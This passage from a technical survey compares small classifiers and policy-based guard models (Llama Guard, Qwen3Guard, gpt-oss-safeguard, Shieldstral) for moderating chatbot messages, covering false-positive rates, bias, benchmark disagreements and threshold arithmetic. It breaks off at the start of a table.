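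The seven categories were physical harm, hate and defamation, sexual content, self-harm, sensitive information, harmful advice and illegal acts. The F1 column below shows the average over all seven categories on 1,176 harmful prompts from a public benchmark. The false-positive rate comes from 600 harmless prompts, many of them chosen because they look harmful. The times are medians per prompt on a six-core desktop processor.

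| Model | Parameters | Average F1 | False-positive rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies with logistic regression | – | 0.529 | 25.2% | 1 ms |
| MiniLM (encoder) | 22 million | 0.499 | 20.7% | 8 ms |
| DistilBERT (encoder) | 66 million | 0.500 | 10.3% | 24 ms |
| Qwen2.5 (language model) | 0.5 billion | 0.503 | 3.8% | 128 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 1 billion | 0.545 | 11.5% | not measured |
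| Llama Guard 3 8B (the teacher) | 8 billion | 0.556 | 4.8% | not measured |

The 128 ms figure is for a compressed version of the 0.5-billion-parameter student, whose F1 was 0.467. The other figures in that row are for the uncompressed version.

The student model based on word frequencies had the best F1 score, but it also flagged a quarter of the harmless prompts. These results are probably connected, because every prompt in the F1 test was harmful, so flagging too readily did little to lower a model's score. An operator who compared only F1 scores would choose the student most likely to annoy users.

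The largest student had the fewest false positives. It wrongly flagged 23 prompts and the teacher 29, a difference within sampling error, but its lead over the other students is too large to be chance. On a second, harder set of harmful prompts, DistilBERT reached an F1 of 0.618 and the teacher 0.588, again with overlapping margins of error. DistilBERT can therefore roughly match the teacher at recognising harm with less than a hundredth of its parameters, but it raises about twice as many false alarms.

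The researchers also counted how many of 5,761 harmful prompts three of the models passed as safe, regardless of category. DistilBERT missed 22.9%, the teacher 26.4% and the largest student 29.2%. When a model misclassified a harmful prompt, it usually scored it as safe, so most of these errors would leave no trace in an operator's records. More than 98% of the flags were correct, but the test had nearly ten harmful prompts for every harmless one, whereas most prompts in ordinary chat are harmless.

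Most of the models in the table had an F1 above 0.6 for physical harm and sexual content, but F1 for harmful advice stayed between 0.29 and 0.42 for teachers and students alike. Bad medical or financial advice often reads like good advice, and the models usually labeled it safe. The researchers blame their definition of the category, because an 8-billion-parameter teacher did about as badly as a tiny network. A chatbot that discusses health can't rely on a classifier like this to catch a wrong dosage.

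Licence restrictions on training data mattered less than expected. Adding the non-commercial collections changed the 4-million-parameter network's average F1 by only 0.005 and raised its false-positive rate by 2.7 percentage points, though it improved detection of self-harm content. A project that wants to share its classifier freely can probably leave those collections out.

da Cruz Filho and colleagues recommend DistilBERT, because it is five times as fast as the largest student and catches more harm. For a small chatbot the choice is less obvious. Nearly all of its messages are likely to be harmless, and an extra tenth of a second is hard to notice when the reply takes several seconds to generate. The slower student might then be better, provided that its compressed version keeps the low false-positive rate. All of the models learned from English prompts, and the students also inherit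 any blind spots of the teacher that nobody noticed and corrected.

### Written reasoning, and other fast designs

Some recent guard models write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. This is meant to help with hard decisions, but the model has to generate about a hundred tokens before the chatbot can respond. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (June 2026), Na tested whether the reasoning improves the verdicts.

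The test used a public collection of 127,465 examples, each with a verdict and a written chain of reasoning. Na trained the same model on it twice, once to write the reasoning and then the verdict, and once to give only the verdict. The data and the training schedule stayed the same. A third kind of model, an encoder with 395 million parameters called LeanGuard, also learned only from the verdicts. The F1 scores here are out of 100, averaged over public tests of harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals:

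| Model | With reasoning | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1.24 billion parameters | 81.4 | 81.4 |
| T5, 220 million parameters | 73.0 | 80.0 |
| LeanGuard, 395 million parameters | – | 82.9 |

The reasoning made no difference to the larger model and hurt the smaller one. It seems to have justified decisions the model had already made. When Na had a reasoning guard write new reasoning chains for the same inputs and took a majority vote, the verdict changed in only about 5% of cases. LeanGuard needed roughly a hundredth of the computation.

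The models differed more when Na set each one's threshold to flag only 1% of harmless messages. LeanGuard then caught 44.8% of the harmful ones, and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. The reasoning guard scored nearly every message close to 0 or 1, so a strict threshold had few intermediate scores to separate. Despite its F1 of 82.9, even LeanGuard missed more than half of the harmful messages at this setting.

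LeanGuard has a newer design than the model it beat, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The pairs in the table isolate that effect, but only for one way of training models to reason. A written explanation may also be useful in itself, for instance when a user disputes a block.

Na also randomly flipped 10% of LeanGuard's training labels, and the classifier's F1 fell only from 83.0 to 82.2. With 30% flipped, it fell to 80.6. This is encouraging for a volunteer project whose labels are bound to contain mistakes. Random mistakes mostly cancel out, but consistent ones, such as annotators marking one dialect as rude, don't.

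Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) report in *GLiGuard* that another encoder can score close to guard models more than twenty times its size. GLiGuard has 0.3 billion parameters and receives the names of the harm categories along with the message, so an operator can choose which of the supported categories to check. Its average F1 was 87.7 on prompts, compared with 89.4 for the best guard model tested, and 82.7 on replies. On a data-centre graphics card, it took 26 ms to check a short text, while an 8-billion-parameter guard model took 426 ms. Zaratiana and colleagues acknowledge that harmless trigger words can still mislead it. On a test of replies designed to expose this kind of mistake, it scored 74.3, well below the best guard model's 94.7.

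Reflex-Guard uses an encoder to turn each prompt into 384 numbers, which simple classifiers then label as harmful or harmless. The best classifier caught 95.9% of harmful prompts in about 45 ms on a modest graphics card. Plain logistic regression caught 94.7% in 38 ms and flagged 5.4% of the harmless prompts. The encoder took up nearly all of that time. These results may overstate how well the classifiers work, because Ahmed and colleagues took all their harmless prompts from one collection and their harmful prompts from others, so a classifier could do well partly by learning the style of the harmless collection.

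### Social-media comments and chatbot talk

For years, people usually trained chatbot classifiers on website comments, because those were the examples available. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that this worked poorly. It used 10,166 prompts that people had typed into a public demonstration of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, in spring 2023. Software set aside the prompts that were almost certainly harmless, and four researchers labelled the rest. About 7% of all the prompts were toxic.

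Perspective API, a free toxicity-scoring service that Google is now closing, caught 2.7% of the toxic prompts at its recommended threshold. OpenAI's moderation service caught 11.7%. Most of the prompts they flagged were toxic. HateBERT, an open model trained on abusive comments, caught 77.3%, but only 6.3% of the prompts it flagged were toxic.

The services had been trained on social media posts, where people give opinions, whereas chatbot users ask questions and give instructions. "Please write a funny poem about why immigrants are lazy" is politely worded, and a model's training data would contain few examples like it if it consisted of angry comments.

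To measure the effect, Lin and colleagues trained the same encoder on several collections and tested each version on the Vicuna prompts:

| Training collection | F1 on chatbot prompts |
|---|---|
| Jigsaw (online comments) | 28.4 |
| Six earlier collections combined | 42.7 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse aimed at chatbots) | 51.6 |
| ToxicChat | 72.1 |

The ToxicChat version was trained on only about 5,000 examples, while some of the other datasets were much larger. Giving the classifier Vicuna's reply as well as the user's prompt raised the F1 only to 72.6, a gain that could be due to chance.

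Developers now have many collections of chatbot prompts, and the services have changed since 2023, but the problem hasn't gone away. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, trained an encoder with 86 million parameters on each of three collections of prompts and tested it on all three:

| Trained on | F1 on AEGIS 2.0 | F1 on WildGuardMix | F1 on ToxicChat |
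|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS 2.0 | 87.4 | 75.0 | 57.1 |
| WildGuardMix | 81.1 | 87.2 | 57.9 |
| ToxicChat | 72.8 | 65.1 | 76.6 |

Each version of the encoder did best on the collection it was trained on, and some scored 30 points lower on others. Part of the gap exists because each collection has its own policy on what counts as harmful. Islam and Surdeanu also trained the encoder to mark the words behind its classification. This raised the ToxicChat score from 57.1 to 67.6 for the version trained on AEGIS 2.0, but lowered it slightly for the one trained on WildGuardMix.

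A few thousand labelled messages from the chatbot could be more useful than a far larger dataset from elsewhere. A few hundred would be enough to test whether a downloaded classifier works on that chatbot at all.

### Identity words and implied hostility

A small project can also send its messages to a commercial moderation service, and some of these cost nothing. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five of them with more than five million queries between March and August 2024. They used collections with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. The table gives the results for Civil Comments, long comments in which the hostility is mostly explicit, and for SBIC, the real online posts from the Twitch test, where much of it is implied:

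| Service | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: hateful missed | SBIC: harmless flagged | SBIC: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Perspective API | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |

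Google's service missed little hate because it flagged text so readily, including more than half of the harmless text. The other four missed far more hate when it was implied, and OpenAI's and Perspective's services missed more than half of the implied hate. On a third collection, made up of short, explicit posts, every service flagged at least 41% of the harmless ones.

Much of this over-flagging comes from the names of groups. In one test, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. Hartmann and colleagues also took sentences and changed only the name of the group, from a majority to a minority. Substituting the word "gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.5, an increase of that size would block a sentence that otherwise scored 0.3.

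In the collection of short posts, 85% of the sentences that contained a neutral term for a minority were labeled "hate speech". A classifier trained on such data can lower its loss by treating the term itself as evidence of hate speech.

Classifiers can also make the reverse mistake and miss hostility that doesn't use the usual words. The researchers read 1,086 of the misses and attributed 19% to 28% of them, depending on the service, to implied hate, such as a sentence that ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin. Friendly words like "lucky" and "brave" also lowered the scores of hateful sentences. The researchers thought 7% to 12% of the supposed misses were harmless sentences that had been mislabeled.

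Some harmful messages can't be identified from their wording. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) gives the example "don't tell your mum about our chats", which is a warning sign of grooming when an unknown adult sends it to a 13-year-old but innocent when an older sibling sends it while planning a surprise present. A classifier that receives only the message has to give both the same score.

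### Dialects and weaker languages

Classifiers trained on people's judgements also learn people's prejudices about how others talk. Sabadin and colleagues describe research from 2019 in which models trained on common hate-speech collections were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. The annotators had contributed to this bias. They were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in.

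Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found a similar gap in toxic-bert, a popular open classifier trained on the Jigsaw comments and just the kind of model a small project might download. The test used 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English:

| | African American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Average toxicity score | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Average identity-hate score | 0.046 | 0.005 |

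Another model assigned the dialect labels, and Ghimire assumed that every tweet was harmless without having anyone check, so some of the difference between the dialects may reflect what the tweets were about. Comparing two sentences that differ by only one word avoids that problem. Toxic-bert scored "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" at 0.68 and the same sentence with "Muslim" at 0.90, so a threshold of 0.7 would block only the second. On the tweets, no threshold removed the gap between the dialects, except those at which the filter flags everything or nothing.

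More training examples of the right kind can help classifiers. Sabadin and colleagues cite HateCheck, a set of test sentences from 2021. Four models classified its harmless swearing almost perfectly but got only about 18% to 40% of its harmless reclaimed slurs right. Training datasets contain plenty of friendly swearing but very little friendly use of slurs.

The same shortage is worse in languages other than English. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, from a keyword list to two current multilingual guard models, in eleven languages. The test sentences came in pairs that shared a slur or a swear word but used it differently. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling harmful sentences from harmless ones. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and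 in Hindi written with Latin letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew.

As with a word list, an operator can easily miss that a classifier flags almost nothing in a particular language. Its false-positive rate there will be very low, so only harmful test messages in that language will expose the problem.

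## Guard models that judge messages against a written policy

A small classifier learns its policy from labelled examples. If the operator of a homework chatbot decides to allow mild swearing but block requests for finished essays, the classifier needs new examples and more training. A guard model is a language model, so its instructions can include the written policy. The operator can then change the policy by editing the text, though how well the guard follows the new version depends on how its developers trained it.

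### From policy to verdict

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, described a design that many later guards share. They trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on prompts that have four parts:

1. The policy, a numbered list of harm categories with a description of each.
2. The task, which is to judge either the user's message or the chatbot's reply.
3. The conversation.
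4. The format of the answer.

The guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line. If the verdict is "unsafe", it lists the codes of the violated categories on the second line. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The correct verdict is "safe" for the question and "unsafe" for the reply, with the code for criminal planning.

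A model trained this way could memorise what its developers consider harmful and ignore the policy. To discourage that, Inan and colleagues deleted the violated categories from the policy in some training examples and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers so no number had a fixed meaning.

### A homework policy and one unclear message

OpenAI's guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard, expects the operator to write the policy. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends four sections: instructions, definitions, criteria and examples. Here is a short invented policy for a homework chatbot:

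> Instructions: Classify the student's last message, using earlier messages as context. Answer "safe" or "unsafe". If unsafe, give the code on the next line.
>
> Definitions: "Finished work" is text that a student could hand in as their own.
>
> H1, violence. Unsafe: asking for help to hurt or threaten a real person. Safe: violence in history, literature or science.
>
> H2, finished work. Unsafe: asking the chatbot to write something the student will hand in. Safe: explanations, outlines, quotations from published works, and comments on the student's own draft.
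>
> Examples: "Why did Brutus kill Caesar?" is safe. "Write my essay about Brutus" is unsafe, H2.

A student types, "I need Brutus's speech about killing Caesar by tomorrow." A word list that contains "kill" and uses lemmatisation would flag this message. H1 doesn't apply, because the killing is in a play. H2 is harder to judge, because Shakespeare wrote such a speech and the policy allows quotations, but the deadline suggests that the student might want a new speech to hand in.

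The guard's uncertainty shows up in the probabilities behind its verdict. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each position it calculates a probability for every token it could write. Suppose that for the first token of the verdict it gives "unsafe" 0.42 and "safe" 0.54, with the remaining 0.04 spread over irrelevant tokens. The score uses only the two verdicts:

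score = P(unsafe) ÷ [P(unsafe) + P(safe)] = 0.42 ÷ 0.96 ≈ 0.44

With a threshold of 0.5, the message passes. But if the student had written earlier, "We have to make up a speech for one of the characters," the probabilities might be 0.90 and 0.08. The score would then be 0.92, and the guard would return "unsafe" and "H2". All these numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the prompt should include the earlier messages.

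Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, write the same calculation for a guard that answers "yes" or "no", using the raw values z that the model produces before it converts them to probabilities:

s = e^(z_yes) ÷ [e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no)]

This equals the sigmoid of z_yes − z_no, so a guard's score comes from the same function as a small classifier's.

Some software discards the score, such as the tool Mozilla.ai describes in *Llama Guard*, which returns only the verdict and category codes, so the operator has no threshold to adjust. Guards that write out their reasoning first also produce less useful scores, since the one Na tested scored nearly everything close to 0 or 1.

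The operator can also deal with the unclear message in the policy itself by adding "If the student might want a quotation, answer safe." OpenAI advises stating which rule takes priority when rules conflict and avoiding vague words such as "usually". Its early tests suggest that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best, so the homework policy has room for several more examples. Putting several policies in one prompt slightly lowers accuracy.

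### Set categories and policies supplied at run time

Llama Guard 4, the current version of Meta's guard, has fourteen categories, from violent crimes to the abuse of tools that run code. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, has nine, and Google's ShieldGemma has four. None of the three has a category for finished homework. Operators can rewrite Llama Guard 4's category descriptions, and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* provides a template for doing so, but Meta trained the model on its own list.

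The designs overlap. OpenAI's guide describes ShieldGemma as having a fixed set of categories, while Calvi and colleagues count it among the guards that accept a policy at run time. Both descriptions are partly right, because ShieldGemma receives a written guideline with each request but was trained on only a few kinds of harm.

OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard to apply whatever policy the operator supplies. The model writes out its reasoning about the policy before it gives a verdict, and the operator can read that reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives two examples that have little to do with the usual categories: a gaming forum looking for posts about cheating, and a product review site looking for reviews that are probably fake.

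Shieldstral, which Mistral released in August 2026, turns the policy into a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this message ask for finished work to hand in?" It answers with a single token, so it needs much less computation per verdict than a guard that reasons at length. But Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* recommends one question per policy, so the homework chatbot would run the guard twice per message, once for H1 and once for H2. It could instead list both categories in the instructions and ask one broad question, but then the answer wouldn't show which rule the message had broken.

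Guard models need training to follow an unfamiliar policy. Calvi and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmless texts so that each broke one rule but not a similar one. For instance, a text about a kidnapping might appear once with a question about kidnapping and once with a question about physical assault. The correct answer is "yes" to the first and "no" to the second, so the guard can't succeed just by recognising that the text is unpleasant.

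They measured the effect on policies that differed from the ones in training. The underlying model caught no violations before safety training and 46.0% of them after training on public collections of safety data, which gave it an F1 score of 61.1 out of 100. Adding the rewritten texts raised the F1 to 84.4. The finished Shieldstral, which combines several trained versions, scored 91.3 on a separate test of the same kind, compared with 94.1 for gpt-oss-safeguard.

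The researchers generated that test with a method similar to the one used for Shieldstral's training data, which may have favoured their own model. Every category in the test was a type of harm or crime. Both guards can probably handle a new definition of harassment, but the test offers much weaker evidence that they can apply a rule about finished homework.

### Sizes, licences and hardware

The developers' pages give the basic requirements: Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* and *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, and Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026).

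| Guard | Parameters | Licence | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | Llama 4 Community License | One graphics card |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | Apache 2.0 | Depends on size |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 21 billion | Apache 2.0 | Graphics card with 16 GB |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 117 billion | Apache 2.0 | One H100, a data-centre card |
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | Apache 2.0 | Graphics card with 16 GB |

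A guard model that runs on one graphics card may still need an expensive card. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the weights of Llama Guard 4 take up about 24 GB. Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026) says that Shieldstral has 3.8 billion parameters in total, so its weights need about 7.6 GB, and Mistral gives instructions for compressing them further. Volunteers have adapted it to much smaller hardware, and litert-community's conversion, *Shieldstral-1.0-3B*, runs on a phone or tablet. In the Qwen family, Qwen's files for one 0.6-billion-parameter version take up only 1.21 GB.

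Apache 2.0 allows people to use, change and redistribute a model, including commercially, with few conditions. Meta sets more conditions for Llama Guard 4. To download it, a person has to give their full legal name, date of birth and organisation. Anyone who distributes a product containing it must include the licence agreement and display "Built with Llama". A hobbyist can manage these conditions, but they also apply to everyone who copies the project.

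### Fourteen guards on 79,331 samples

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), the largest recent comparison of open guards, tested fourteen guards on 79,331 samples from four public collections and produced a surprising ranking. Of the samples, 54.7% counted as unsafe. Six of the fourteen guards are listed below, with false-positive rates calculated from the published recall, precision and sample counts.

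| Guard | Parameters | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 84.0% | 68.8% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety (NVIDIA) | 8 billion | 77.3% | 74.9% | 31% |
| DuoGuard | 0.5 billion | 63.6% | 76.1% | 24% |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 45.5% | 82.2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 33.3% | 78.5% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 24.9% | 80.7% | 7% |

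Qwen3Guard ranked first of the fourteen guard models by recall, Llama Guard twelfth and gpt-oss-safeguard thirteenth. Harsh and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between size and recall. They conclude that larger guards aren't safer, and they call guards with low recall dangerous.

But recall alone is a poor way to rank filters. A program that flagged every message would rank first, with a recall of 100%. On these samples, it would have a precision of 54.7% and a higher F1 (0.71) than eight of the fourteen guards. Qwen3Guard flagged nearly half of the samples labelled safe, a rate that would make any small chatbot unusable for ordinary conversation.

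Much of Qwen3Guard's lead depends on Harsh and colleagues' decision to count its "controversial" verdict as unsafe. The model's other two verdicts are "safe" and "unsafe". Its developers created the "controversial" label by training strict and lenient versions of the model and marking the examples on which those versions disagreed. When Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as safe instead, recall fell from 84.0% to 46.8% and precision rose from 68.8% to 89.1%, which would have put Qwen3Guard tenth.

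Under the lenient count, Qwen3Guard's false-positive rate works out to about 7%, the same as gpt-oss-safeguard's, but Qwen3Guard still caught nearly twice as many of the unsafe samples. So strictness explains why Qwen3Guard ranked first, but only part of its advantage over gpt-oss-safeguard. The labels could explain some of the rest.

### Where the labels came from

RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web, supplied all of the safe samples and 85% of the whole set. The benchmark labelled a sample from this collection unsafe if its highest toxicity score from Perspective API was above 0.5, with no human labelling. Perspective had trouble with implied hate and chatbot prompts in earlier tests, so a guard could lose points by disagreeing with a weaker classifier.

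The cut-off also falls where the samples are most crowded. Harsh and colleagues report how many samples would count as unsafe at other cut-offs, which puts 56% of the RealToxicityPrompts samples between 0.4 and 0.6. A small change in score could therefore change the labels for more than half of the collection. The top three guards kept their order when the researchers moved the cut-off, but that doesn't show the labels are correct, because every version used the same toxicity scores.

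The researchers averaged the scores of each sentence opening in the collection and its continuation, but they describe testing the guards only on prompts. If an opening scored 0.2 and its continuation 0.9, the average would be 0.55, and the test would count a miss against a guard that correctly passed the harmless opening.

Policy differences add to this. The benchmark treats profanity as a harm, but Llama Guard 4 has no category for it and caught 12.1% of those samples. Qwen3Guard, whose policy includes offensive language and insults under "Unethical Acts", caught 76.3%. The gap was much smaller on violence, which both policies cover, with 80.7% for Llama Guard and 98.0% for Qwen3Guard. Policy doesn't explain all of Llama Guard's misses, though, because it caught only 32.8% of the hate speech and 20.5% of the threats, both of which Meta's categories cover at least in part.

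Recall also varied greatly by collection:

| Guard | RealToxicityPrompts | BeaverTails | HarmBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 80.1% | 94.8% | 100% | 54.5% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 37.9% | 65.3% | 81.6% | 89.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 22.0% | 63.1% | 92.2% | 92.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 20.2% | 36.3% | 80.6% | 83.1% |

HarmBench and StrongREJECT consist of harmful requests to a language model, which are much closer to what a chatbot receives than a fragment of a web page is. Llama Guard caught over 90% of the requests in each. Qwen3Guard did worst of these four on StrongREJECT. But after filtering, the two collections together contributed only 257 samples, so they barely affected the overall ranking. They also contained no safe samples, so a model could achieve good recall on them by flagging too much.

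The benchmark covered only English and didn't test how the guards judge a chatbot's replies. It is decent evidence that these guards differ greatly in strictness and that some miss a lot of rude or hostile web text, but it does little to show which one would protect the users of a particular chatbot.

### Why the rankings disagree

Llama Guard 4 did better in Meta's own test. In English, it caught 69% of harmful replies, averaged over Meta's categories, with a false-positive rate of 11%. Harsh and colleagues' figures imply the same false-positive rate but less than half the recall. Meta wrote its test for the policy the model was trained on, and left out comparisons with competitors because their policies differ.

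Mistral also compared competing models, and gpt-oss-safeguard ranked near the top in its results, but near the bottom in Harsh and colleagues'. The table shows both sets of F1 scores, out of 100, on three collections of user prompts. Mistral used larger versions of Qwen3Guard (8 billion parameters instead of 4) and ShieldGemma (9 billion instead of 2).

| Guard | Harsh and colleagues | WildGuardTest | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation |
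|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 75.6 | 88.2 | 75.6 | 74.7 |
| ShieldGemma | 58.6 | 46.0 | 62.4 | 78.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 46.8 | 74.3 | 51.0 | 73.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 38.0 | 87.3 | 79.8 | 84.0 |
| Shieldstral | not tested | 88.1 | 84.1 | 81.4 |

Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard tied with an average of 84.9 across Mistral's text tests. Mistral has an interest in the result. Its researchers kept the test samples out of the training data, but they trained on a wide range of public safety datasets and adjusted the strictness to suit each one. Shieldstral may therefore have learned how the people who labelled these benchmarks tend to judge messages, an advantage it would not have on an operator's own messages.

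Two tests of gpt-oss-safeguard on the BeaverTails collection show how much the set-up matters. In Mistral's test of replies, the model had an F1 of 83.8, which requires a recall of at least 72%. Harsh and colleagues measured a recall of 36.3% on their selection from the collection, but they tested prompts without replies, so the guard may never have received the text that people had labelled harmful. Mistral also set the model's reasoning effort to high. Each team had to supply a policy because gpt-oss-safeguard has none of its own, so a benchmark of such a guard partly measures how well the policy was written.

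Even a careful team can't write one policy that suits every collection, because the collections disagree about what is harmful. The Qwen team tested its 4-billion-parameter guard with "controversial" counted both ways:

| Collection | F1, controversial = unsafe | F1, controversial = safe |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 90.8 | 76.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.3 | 80.7 |
| ToxicChat | 69.5 | 82.8 |

The model gave the same verdicts in both columns. The strict count scored 14.5 points higher on Aegis and more than 12 points lower on each of the others. The Qwen team suggests that some annotators pass a borderline prompt and rely on the chatbot to answer it safely, while others want to stop it at the start. For its headline average, the team used whichever count scored better on each collection. An operator can't make that choice without labelled messages.

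Different teams can also get different scores from the same test. The Qwen team and Mistral both ran Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma 9B on the same five prompt collections. Their F1 scores for Llama Guard 4 differed by at most 1.3 points, but their scores for ShieldGemma differed by 3.5 to 10.4 points. ShieldGemma takes a guideline with each request, so different guideline wording is a likely cause, though other settings may have contributed.

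Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* publishes the exact prompts and policies it used, which makes such differences easier to trace. The testing company partnered with NVIDIA, whose own guards were in the comparison, but says it conducted the analysis independently. The benchmark uses 7,232 prompts from WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest. Most of the ToxicChat prompts are harmless, and XSTest includes 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words. An overly strict guard loses points for flagging these harmless prompts, which a ranking by recall would not penalize.

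The published prompts also show that the guards didn't all apply the same rules. The policy for gpt-oss-safeguard explicitly allows a steamy romance scene between consenting adults, while Llama Guard 4 used its own categories, which include erotica. The two guards could therefore give opposite verdicts on the same love scene, each correct under its own policy, but only one would match the benchmark's label. Artificial Analysis concludes that no single guard is best and that the choice depends on which mistakes are acceptable in a given product.

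### When a guard model is worth the memory

For a small project, memory is usually the first obstacle. A 16 GB graphics card that already holds the chatbot's model may have no room for gpt-oss-safeguard. Shieldstral would fit beside a small chatbot model, especially in compressed form. The smallest Qwen3Guard needs even less memory and is almost as accurate as the version with 8 billion parameters. Its average F1 on the English prompt tests was 88.1, against 90.0 for the larger version, though both averages are higher because they use the better count for each collection.

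A guard model is most useful when the policy is unusual or likely to change, or when the operator has no labelled messages. The homework chatbot meets all these conditions. No downloadable classifier is likely to recognise a request for finished work. The teacher who runs the chatbot can write the rule in an afternoon and revise it after the first complaints.

A small classifier may do just as well for common categories that rarely change. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and it will be faster and cheaper to run. In Harsh and colleagues' benchmark, EthicalEye, a classifier with 270 million parameters, caught 92.3% of the profanity and 89.5% of the harassment, more than any of the larger guards. But it caught only 18.6% of the violence and flagged over a third of the safe samples. An operator who mainly wants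 to keep insults out of a game chat could reasonably start with a classifier of this size, but it would be a bad choice for a chatbot that people might ask about weapons.

An operator who can't keep a guard running beside the chatbot can still use one occasionally. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* shows how to run the model on a T4, a modest graphics card available through Google Colab. The teacher could have Shieldstral label a few thousand old messages for finished work, correct a sample by hand, and train a small classifier on the result, much as da Cruz Filho and colleagues did with labels from Llama Guard 3. The classifier would run on an ordinary processor, but the teacher would have to repeat the labelling and training whenever the homework policy changed.

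## Choosing thresholds and combining filters

An operator must set a threshold before using scores from a classifier or a guard model to filter messages. Published tests rarely show how many mistakes a given threshold would cause on an ordinary day, but an operator can work this out from the filter's recall r, its false-positive rate f, and the share h of the chatbot's messages that are harmful.

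### From a published test to a day's mistakes

Out of N messages, hN are harmful, and the filter flags rhN of those. The other (1 − h)N are harmless, and it flags f(1 − h)N of them. Dividing the harmful flags by all the flags cancels out N and gives the precision:

precision = rh ÷ [rh + f(1 − h)]

The hypothetical chatbot from earlier receives 10,000 messages a day, of which 1% are harmful. Two of the small classifiers that da Cruz Filho and colleagues trained would perform like this on it:

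| Classifier | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful caught (of 100) | Harmless flagged (of 9,900) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 77.1% | 10.3% | 77 | 1,020 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 70.8% | 3.8% | 71 | 376 | 16% |

Someone who read all of DistilBERT's flagged messages would find that about one in fourteen was harmful. The precision reported in the same study is higher, at 98.6% for DistilBERT and 99.4% for the Qwen student, because 5,761 of the 6,361 test prompts were harmful. That makes h 0.906, and the formula then gives these same figures.

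A rearranged version shows how good a filter has to be:

harmful flags ÷ harmless flags = (r ÷ f) × h ÷ (1 − h)

DistilBERT is 7.5 times as likely to flag a harmful message as a harmless one, and the Qwen student is 18.6 times as likely. When harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, a filter needs a ratio of 99 for half of its flags to be correct. To reach that ratio at its current recall, DistilBERT would need a false-positive rate below 0.8%.

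Few operators know h, so it makes sense to try several values, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends for defences against deception:

| Share of harmful messages | Precision, DistilBERT | Precision, Qwen student |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 1% | 7% | 16% |
| 3% | 19% | 37% |
| 6% | 32% | 54% |

The last two rows are close to what researchers have found in large collections of real chatbot conversations. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 2.9% of user messages in *ShareChat* (2025), about 3.1% in a collection named LMSYS-Chat-1M, and 6.05% in *WildChat* (2024). But those are shares of flagged messages, and some of the flags must be wrong. If a filter flags a share q of all messages, then q = rh + f(1 − h), which gives:

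h = (q − f) ÷ (r − f)

If the Qwen student flagged 6% of a chatbot's messages, for example, the estimated harmful share would be only 3.3%.

### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold lets more messages through, both harmful and harmless. The table shows results for an invented classifier at four thresholds on the same 10,000 messages. At 0.5, it matches the hypothetical filter from earlier. The last column gives its F1 on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages.

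| Threshold | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged | Precision | F1, daily traffic | F1, balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
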